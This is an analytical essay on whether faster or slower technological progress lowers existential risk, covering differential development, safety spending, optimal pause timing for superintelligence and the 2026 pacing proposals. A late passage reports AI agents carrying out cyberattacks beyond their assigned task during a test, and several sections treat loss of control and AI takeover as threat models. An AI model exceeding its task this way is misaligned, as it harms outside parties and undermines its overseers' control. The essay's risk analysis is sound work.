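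Christiano had already given more specific reasons in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. He argued that wars and accidents do not speed up as much as the economy does, so a world that reaches a technology sooner will have had fewer wars along the way and be under less pressure when deciding how to use it. For example, if the chance of a major war were 0.5 percent a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent over the next 20 years and about 18 percent over the next 40.

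People also don't age faster when the economy grows faster, so Christiano suggested that if everything became 1 percent more efficient, a person would get about 1 percent more education over a lifetime. He expected better education and better public debate to help people handle AI well. When pressed for an example, he imagined someone correctly choosing to wait rather than switch on a dangerous AI.

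Yudkowsky replied that faster growth also brings that decision forward, leaving less time to develop deep theories beforehand. He also pointed out that the movement to prevent such disasters was growing faster than the economy. If that continues, it matters a good deal, because something that grows by 10 percent a year is nearly seven times as large after 20 years and 45 times after 40. But another participant noted that economic growth probably speeds up the movement too, though less than one for one, and no movement can outgrow the economy forever.

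They also disagreed about how likely this story was. Christiano listed five claims behind it, including that dangerous AI would come quite soon and that research done in sequence was the main obstacle. He gave each claim a probability of at most one half, and gave less than 1 percent to all five being true. Yudkowsky answered that almost any event, including the moon landing, looks improbable when broken into enough steps, especially if some are unnecessary. He also considered several of the claims very likely.

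The dispute about probability is more about how much the effect matters than about its direction. The ordinary benefits of growth could easily outweigh the effect if Yudkowsky's story is very unlikely, but they might not if it is likely. AI has advanced much faster since 2013 than Christiano's doubts about timing would suggest. This makes the story's timing harder to dismiss, but it gives less support to the claim about sequence.

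Economic growth is also a poor measure of how fast dangerous technology advances. One reader observed that research is such a small part of the world economy that other influences can easily affect it more than growth does, and Yudkowsky agreed. A cold war between the United States and China could slow the economy while greatly speeding up military research. There would then be less wealth to spend on safety, and dangerous inventions would arrive sooner.

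### Changing the order of inventions

If some research adds danger and other research reduces it, we need not treat them alike. In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other risks, so that protection arrives before the danger.

*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) sets out the idea as a principle for research policy and distinguishes three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as better containment does for a virology laboratory. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, and the paper's best-known example is low-emission energy, which governments have subsidised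 ahead of the alternatives for decades.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the speed of progress. Suppose, for example, that a tool for designing viruses arrives in 20 years and a countermeasure arrives in 50. The tool carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year until the countermeasure exists.

| Policy | Tool arrives | Countermeasure arrives | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
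| None | Year 20 | Year 50 | 0.06 |
| Half speed for all research | Year 40 | Year 100 | 0.12 |
| Double speed for all research | Year 10 | Year 25 | 0.03 |
| Countermeasure 15 years earlier | Year 20 | Year 35 | 0.03 |
| Countermeasure 30 years earlier | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |

Bringing one invention forward by 15 years achieves as much as doubling the speed of all research, and would surely cost far less. Differential development also works when safety advances on its own schedule rather than with technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, a society whose technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5 has a 14 percent chance of survival. It could raise that to 37 percent by giving up all technological progress, or it could keep its progress and reach the same figure by making x fall with the power 2.5 instead of 2.

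Choosing a safer path of technological development fits the growth argument better than a general slowdown does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern only how fast technology advances along a given path, so they are not evidence against switching paths. A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests raising the share of resources that goes to safety without trying to change growth, and thinks most people who worry about existential risk are already working on that.

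Dangerous research is hard to separate from protective research. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of nature can serve both purposes. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Gene therapists need to know how a virus can enter human cells and escape the immune system, and somebody making a biological weapon would want to know the same thing.

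Nielsen's example from AI is Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the resulting model is very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. But they released it openly, and Nielsen thinks anyone could quickly restore the missing ability by training it further on those viruses. Companies working on gene therapy have a commercial reason to do so. Holding back only the dangerous part of a field may therefore delay that part very little.

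Speeding up defences avoids some of this difficulty. Nielsen compares the problem to fire, which people control through building materials, alarms and inspections rather than by trying to invent a harmless match. He mentions securing buildings against airborne disease as a similar defence against pathogens. Somebody who wants to change the order of inventions will probably do better by speeding up such defences than by speeding up basic science, which advances both protective and dangerous technologies. Even then, it is easy to misjudge which inventions will be protective.

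### Whether anyone spends enough on safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, a planner gives up the optimal amount of consumption for safety. They acknowledge in a footnote that Shulman and Thornley think actual policy is far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate.

The earlier estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points comes from Shulman and Thornley's chapter, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). By a rough calculation, that reduction corresponds to about eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so the programme would cost about $50,000 for each death it prevented. If the United States paid the full cost and counted only its own 340 million people, the figure would be about $1.2 million. Both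 are well below the $10 million that forty more years of life are worth at Jones's value of $250,000 a year, so the programme looks like a bargain.

On these figures, the benefit to people alive today justifies the programme, even without counting future generations. But the figures are based on a 1.85 percent risk over the decade, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner note comes from Ord's educated guesses. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of only about 0.15 percent a decade between 2030 and 2050. If the programme removed the same proportion of that smaller risk, it would cost nearly $15 million for each American death prevented and about $600,000 for each death prevented worldwide. It would then be worthwhile for the world but not for the United States acting alone, which is a good reason to expect too little spending.

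In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones similarly finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI can be justified even for people who care nothing about future generations. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

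The recommended amounts are so large because of the value placed on life. If forty more years of life are worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American consumes in a year. The argument's weak point is the uncertainty about how much risk the money would remove. Spending that eliminated the danger would be worth a huge sum, but even a great danger would not justify spending that had no effect on it. Jones's case for spending more therefore depends on some confidence that safety research works.

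One percent of American income is about $300 billion a year, or three thousand times Ord's estimate of what the world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. Rich countries do spend this much on dangers they take seriously. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

Private companies will provide some safety without government involvement. Nielsen argues that markets provide it well when customers notice the harm quickly and blame the seller, as airline passengers do, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. AI companies work hard to make their products do what customers ask, because customers pay for that. Nielsen thinks much of this work also speeds up AI, which brings forward dangers for which customers won't hold any particular company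 responsible.

Competition can also divert resources away from safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk rises.

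Giving every company more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once the technology arrives, depending on the size of the market. The effect reverses at a critical market size. Below that size, companies can expect to gain from building the technology, while above it they race even though each expects to be worse off for having built it.

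Greater wealth may not make an industry like AI safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, extra resources make people safer once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety. When companies compete, however, extra resources may make people less safe, and the number of competitors can matter as much as the technology. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Most of these would change the incentives to race without requiring the whole economy to grow more slowly.

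### How badly policy would have to fail

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology can lower cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They don't say how severe or lasting it must be, which depends much more on what makes a government act than on how generous the government is.

Faster technological progress can still reduce existential risk when governments always spend too little on safety. In the earlier example, twenty countries each ignored the benefits of their safety spending to the others, and the chance of survival fell to about 2 percent. But those countries still adopted stricter safety measures as technology advanced. A leap in technology would have led them to adopt those measures sooner, so it would still have lowered the risk.

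The result is different if safety measures start on a fixed date. Suppose the government in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation does nothing until a certain year, whatever the level of technology, and then adopts the best policy. The table gives a rough calculation of the effect of a ten-year leap in technology today.

| Years until safety policy starts | Effect of the leap on cumulative risk |
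|---|---|
| 25 (the best date without the leap) | −0.010 |
| 42 | None |
| 60 | +0.013 |
| 100 | +0.064 |

The leap makes the world about 22 percent more dangerous in every year until the policy begins. After that, the world is ten years further along the falling part of the hazard curve, so each year is safer than it would have been. If the government starts 17 years late, the harm and the benefit cancel, and if it starts any later, the leap raises the overall risk. That delay is much shorter than "severe and lasting" might suggest.

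In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a related case in which policy is optimal throughout. Technology barely advances for 99 years, then grows exponentially, and the government starts to act in year 100. A sudden rise in the level of technology at the start increases cumulative risk, because it adds danger for nearly a century and saves only a little time afterwards. Here the problem is the long stall, during which the world stays at a more dangerous level of technology and optimal policy does not yet call for any safety measures.

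Real governments probably don't wait for a fixed date, and they don't respond at once either. A more realistic possibility is that they respond with a fixed delay, so that today's safety policy would have been right for the technology of L years ago. Technology has since grown by a factor of e^(gL), where g is its growth rate. In the simulation's formula, the delay therefore multiplies the hazard rate by e^(αgL). Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level in proportion to 1/g, so total risk is proportional to

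e^(αgL) / g,

if the policy for each level of technology stays the same. This is smallest when

g = 1 / (αL).

With α at 1, as in the simulation, the safest growth rate is 10 percent a year if governments are 10 years behind, 4 percent if they are 25 years behind, and 2 percent if they are 50 years behind. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, slower growth is safer only when governments are more than 50 years behind. This fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's claim, in their December 2025 abstract, that the risk-minimising growth rate "may easily be high".

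Nuclear weapons give some idea of how long the delay might be. The United States exploded the first one in 1945. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Delays of 18 and 23 years would make the safest growth rate 4 to 6 percent. However, the treaties did not remove the danger, and a fully adequate response may still be missing.

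The same formula gives much less reassuring results when growth is very fast. Growiec and Prettner suggest that output might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year after an AI takeover. If people stayed in charge and technology grew by 25 percent a year, slowing down would reduce cumulative risk whenever safety policy was more than four years behind.

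## Temporary pauses that buy time for safety work

A government whose safety policy is years behind its technology could pause technological progress until the policy catches up, then resume, rather than slow down permanently. Because the pause is temporary, its only downside is the risk people face while it lasts.

### When another month of waiting lowers risk

Suppose a society has stopped just before a dangerous advance. Let A be the cumulative risk it will face after it resumes, m the share of that risk that another month of safety work would remove, and w the hazard it endures during the month. Waiting for that month lowers cumulative risk only if

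m × A > w.

If the risk ahead is 0.2 and a month of safety work removes 1 percent of it, pausing for that month lowers the risk by 0.002. If the society faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year while it waits, the month adds only about 0.00008, so the society should keep waiting. If the safety work achieves nothing, the pause only adds risk.

In 2021, Damon Binder applied this reasoning to a single decision: when to deploy a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people. In his model, humanity faces a background hazard s from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, until it deploys the AI. Deployment causes an existential catastrophe with probability p. If it goes well, the AI protects humanity from the other dangers. Safety work lowers p at a rate k per year. The chance of surviving a wait of t years and then the deployment is e^(−st) × (1 − p), so cumulative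 risk is

X = s × t − ln(1 − p).

Each year of waiting adds s to the first term and takes about k × p / (1 − p) off the second. Waiting lowers the total until these are equal, which happens when

p = s / (s + k).

In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work lowers the risk of deployment by 10 percent a year. Humanity should then deploy the AI once the risk falls to about 1 percent. The table applies his formula to an AI that would carry a 20 percent risk today.

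| Background hazard, per year | Risk to accept if p falls 10% a year | Wait | Risk to accept if p falls 1% a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 69 years | 0.2% | 461 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 9% | 79 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 50% | None |

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, but that result depends on Stern's figure for the background hazard. With Ord's estimate for nuclear war and climate change (top row), humanity should wait until the risk is fifty times smaller. In every row, humanity should eventually deploy the AI, however dangerous it is, because waiting forever makes catastrophe certain.

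Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it faces a 1 percent chance of destruction each year, its own interests favor deploying AI once the risk of doing so falls to 9 percent. A new safety technique could then increase existential risk. For example, the technique might cut the risk of deployment from 12 to 8 percent and lead the government to deploy its AI at once, when otherwise nobody would have deployed one until the risk was close to 1 percent.

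### Counting the deaths that happen during the wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it, and might do best to wait a while for a better surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

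Bostrom weighs the harms and benefits of waiting only for people alive now, not for future generations. He leaves the question of how to minimise existential risk to later work, so his results don't show which timing would give humanity the best chance of survival.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching the AI at once and never launching it. People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect another 1,400. Launching raises their life expectancy if

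(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let d be the death rate today, 2.5 percent a year, and d₁ the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent. They should launch when the risk has fallen to

p = (d − d₁) / (d + k).

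This is Binder's rule with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction hazard, apart from the small term d₁. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people in Bostrom's model should launch when it reaches about 19 percent, whereas Binder's society would wait until it reaches about 1 percent. The table gives the best delay according to Bostrom's formula.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
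|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is often short when safety work is very slow too, because people would die during the wait while safety barely improved. Waiting more than about five years is justified only when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate or slow pace.

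Bostrom's formula recommends short delays because it counts more than existential catastrophe. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, it recommends waiting about 9 years. If only existential catastrophe mattered, Binder's formula would recommend waiting about 38 years with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and about 75 years with a hazard of 0.002 percent.

Bostrom adds several complications, but none changes the general pattern. If people discount future years by 3 percent, the 9-year wait becomes about 11, because much of the benefit of a very long life is far away. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to less than 7 years. Even an unlimited improvement would not bring it below 3.6 years, since people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. People should also be somewhat more cautious if the tenth extra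 century of life is worth less to them than the first.

### Reaching capability quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, people could launch the AI today, and safety work always proceeds at the same rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions. Before anyone has built a superintelligent AI, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a system is ready, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, roughly the earlier rate for several years, and very slow progress after that.

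Safety work moves fastest just after an AI system is ready, so a month of waiting is most valuable then, before anyone deploys the system widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because it can also be worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach the time of rapid safety work sooner.

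Testing is also a reason not to fix the length of a pause in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Researchers test it each time they cut its risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but not a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

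The pause should be shorter if other AI systems are making the world more dangerous in the meantime, for example by helping people build biological weapons. It could be much longer if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

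He also lists ways a real pause could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, and people may then refuse to pause again when it would help. Research may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. A brief moratorium may also become permanent. For these reasons he most favours a leading developer using up part of its lead on safety, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up, though the lead may be only a few months.

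### Objections to what Bostrom counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, then retreating under criticism to the more modest claim that hurrying would follow from a particular moral standpoint. He calls this a "motte-and-bailey tactic". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postponing the one that includes future generations.

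He adds that the model misrepresents even people alive today, many of whom care about what happens after their death. He thinks few would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

Bostrom replied to similar objections from other readers that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated moral view that is worth examining separately, as he did with the interests of future generations in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. He added that although wanting one's children to live favours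 a later launch, wanting one's parents to live favours an earlier one.

The reply about separate standpoints is fair as far as the mathematics goes, but the paper's opening sentence makes the surgery comparison without that qualification. The comparison also leaves out the important fact that when a patient dies in surgery, the rest of humanity survives. In the simplest model, an AI that killed 97 percent of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years of life would be slightly better than no AI.

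A modest concern for later generations also justifies a much longer pause. Suppose, again, that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

### How much safety research a pause would need

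In these models, AI is dangerous only when someone launches it. In Gan's model, by contrast, developing AI carries state risk and transition risk, and both fall as safety knowledge accumulates. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit delays. He sets the cap at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.92 percent in total. To keep a foreign rival from overtaking, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take 30 months at most.

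Without any safety research, just operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings. At 2.9 months per halving, a laboratory that did only safety research would need at least 17.2 months, which fits into 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months of only safety research would not be enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

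A real policy also has to leave some computing power for building the AI. In Gan's solution, the laboratory does only safety research for 12 months and trains no stronger models. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the full-speed path exactly one year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of the half it would originally have needed. It puts the other seven-eighths into safety until month 30.

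The policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69 percent, it leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a 2 percent risk. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

Customers would receive no AI services for the first 30 months, and would lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. Somebody would also have to pay for the laboratory during those 30 months. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a version with smaller losses would be enough. The laboratory would then spend 7.5 months learning and keep serving customers during the replay, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent. The risk at that productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

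### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group supposes that a good regulatory system could reduce the 75 percent risk to around 40 percent, but says it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers as examples.

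Gan then assumes that the regulation would work like an initial 12-month pause in which computing power doesn't grow. A drop from 75 to 40 percent requires each month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He derives the 2.9 months per halving from that figure and from his assumptions about how much extra computing power would help. These inputs are guesses, so his results are less certain than their precision implies.

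Other forecasters estimate much lower risks. Gan cites an estimate of 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk doesn't make his two promises easier to keep, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would need less safety research.

Productivity matters more than any other unknown here. The next table uses Gan's formula for a pause at the start of the dangerous period. During the pause, computing power stays constant and safety research continues at its usual level. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in each column.

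| Length of pause | Risk at the assumed productivity | At half that productivity | If research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 3 years | 8% | 29% | 77% |
| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 78% |

A pause that produces no useful safety work does little harm in this scenario, because the early models carry a hazard of only about 0.24 percent a month. Other dangers would not change this conclusion much, since at Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year they would add 0.5 percentage points to cumulative risk over five years. An early pause can therefore be justified without much confidence in safety research, as long as the pause ends and no rival uses the time to build something worse.

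### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom recommends pausing late, when researchers have the finished system to work with. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late in development, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, however, the best time to pause is at the very beginning.

The marginal-month condition explains the difference. Pausing later may raise m, because each month of research achieves more. But it also lowers A, because some of the danger has already passed, and raises w, because the laboratory by then has a more dangerous model. In Bostrom's basic model only m changes, since a finished AI is harmless until somebody launches it.

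In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start removes about 0.12 of cumulative risk and adds about 0.002. The two effects are equal at month 15.9 of the 18, and a later pause makes catastrophe more likely. This turning point moves to month 16.7 if the laboratory shifts its research computing power to safety during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it uses it all to serve customers and so learns at half the usual rate.

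Gan also tests the argument for waiting by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn on the first models no longer applies to the last. The best 12-month pause then starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Under these assumptions, pausing too early is only slightly worse than pausing at the best time, but pausing too late can be worse than not pausing.

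Bostrom's assumption that an AI is safe before its launch has also become harder to defend. During a 2026 test, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, this was one of two developments that persuaded Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to call for slower progress. If a system can attack outsiders while it is being tested, studying it for an extra year is risky, so a late pause needs good containment as well as productive research.

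### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded a week later with four options for the United States alone:

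- a temporary pause, during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors judging the risk.

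The group estimates that these measures could gain about a year. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from new American models. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

The group prefers the cap if governments can run it well, because a cap slows companies down only when that reduces risk. It also admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk to allow. If three companies each used their full allowance for 30 months, cumulative risk would reach 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. The group expects the risk to be lower in the early stages, but a monthly cap by itself puts only a very loose limit on total risk.

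Its members also disagree about when to start. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting now would be good, while others expect little or no benefit from it. Slowing down earlier mostly delays the start of the dangerous period and does less to lengthen it.

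In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well (quoted in The Indian Express). His proposal is for a slowdown rather than a pause, because he expected training and technical progress to continue.

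In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the risk from building AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. With the right choices, he wrote, it could be very small. He also called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about the risk more than he argues for it.

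In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, said that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

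Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the time they have in mind. At the productivity Gan assumes, a pause of one or two years lowers the risk from 75 percent to between 40 and 18 percent, which is still very large. Reducing it to about 3 percent takes five years. If safety research is half as productive, a five-year pause still leaves a 14 percent risk.

A pause that long would also create a danger. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power would pile up under an international agreement and could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Gan's replay avoids this by using the extra computing power for safety and keeping development at its original speed, but someone would have to enforce that speed limit after the pause ended.

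## Weighing survival against the other effects of faster progress

The probability of survival measures only whether humanity lasts. Faster progress also brings better lives sooner, and it may change when humanity ends, even if it is certain to end eventually. A policy could therefore do more harm than good even if it makes survival slightly more likely, or be worthwhile even if it makes survival slightly less likely.

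### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the largest potential loss from slower progress. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so with every year of delay, people who could have had good lives never exist. This loss is extremely large to a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness, but Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

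His reason is that a delay loses a few years of a future that might last billions, whereas an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose the future would last τ years, all equally valuable, and a delay of D years would raise the survival probability from S to S + 0.01. The delay is worthwhile if

(S + 0.01) × (τ − D) > S × τ,

which is true for any delay shorter than 1 percent of τ, and for longer ones if S is low. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point justifies a delay of at least ten million years. Bostrom's own estimate is more than ten million. If humanity would last only a million years, one percentage point still justifies a delay of ten thousand.

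Bostrom's argument favours safety over speed only where the two conflict. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a ten-year leap in technology raises the probability of survival from 65 to 65.7 percent. If the future would last a million years, that increase is worth about as much as making it 11,000 years longer. Someone who accepted both Bostrom's argument and the simulation would therefore want faster progress for the sake of safety.

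According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, not the loss from expanding late. Someone who cares only about people alive now would weigh delay very differently, as Bostrom's later work on the timing of superintelligence shows.

### When progress also moves the end

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve whose height, v, is the value humanity achieves per year. The curve stops at time τ, when humanity ends, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Ord does not discount later years. He allows many views about what is valuable, as long as it makes sense to add value up over time.

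In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord questions a standard argument for progress, that if life keeps getting better, reaching each stage sooner seems to make the whole future better. He imagines that technology, institutions, moral norms and everything else suddenly move one year ahead. Whether this improves the future as a whole depends on whether its end also comes a year sooner, as a hypothetical five-year future shows.

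| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 70 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| One year ahead, end one year sooner | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | – | 60 |

In the second row, an asteroid destroys humanity on a fixed date. People skip a year at level 10 and gain one at level 20, which they would not otherwise have reached. In the third row, humanity dies out when somebody invents a particular technology, and faster progress brings that invention forward by a year. People lose the year at level 10 without gaining another, although every year before the end is better than it would have been.

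For a small advance, Ord's approximations are

change in value = (v at the end − v today) × years advanced, if the end date stays fixed;

change in value = −(v today) × years advanced, if the end comes sooner by the same amount.

The death of the sun, a supervolcano or an asteroid would come at the same time whatever people did, but progress could bring forward a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or the slow decay of institutions. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that economists usually avoid the question by assuming that progress continues forever. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each year borrows its improvement from the next and the debt never comes due.

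If q is the chance that the end date is fixed, advancing progress is worthwhile on average when q is greater than the value of a year today divided by the value of a year at the fixed end. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present, q only has to exceed 10 percent, and Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress. The survival probability in the earlier models is roughly the same as q, because survival in those models means lasting until a natural catastrophe. The final years would have to be about 1.5 times as good as today's at the 65 percent survival probability in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and about five times as good at the 19 percent in Aschenbrenner's earlier one.

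Even if the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains one good year however long humanity lasts, while reducing existential risk is worth more the longer the future is. Ord calculates that for a million-year future, most of it spent at a high level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as improving the chance of surviving near-term dangers by one part in a million. He thinks improving that chance would be much easier, since putting all progress a year ahead might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

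A permanent increase in speed has larger effects. If progress becomes 1 percent faster forever and humanity's end comes sooner as a result, people live through the same levels but spend about 1 percent less time at each, so the future loses about 1 percent of its value. If the end date is fixed, the faster progress adds value as long as the final level is above the average. Ord doubts that many inventions permanently increase the speed of progress. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first to do it probably just made it happen earlier.

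### The same slice holds both risk and value

The earlier argument that a leap in technology makes survival more likely by cutting a slice out of the hazard curve applies to state risk. Skipping a year then removes that year's danger as well as a year of life. Ord's second case seems to contradict this argument, but in that simple case the fatal invention lies ahead whatever happens, like a transition risk, so skipping a year loses a year of life without avoiding any of the danger.

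A simple formula includes both effects. Let W be the expected value of the future, measured in years at today's level, and δ the present hazard rate from state risk. If the hazard rate depends only on technology, and no outside event sets the end date, skipping one year changes W by about

δ × W − 1.

The first term is the gain from avoiding a year of danger, and the 1 is the lost year. The table shows the result for futures of different expected value.

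| State risk skipped, per year | W = 1,000 years | W = 10,000 years | W = 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.002% | −0.98 | −0.8 | +19 |
| 0.1% | 0 | +9 | +999 |

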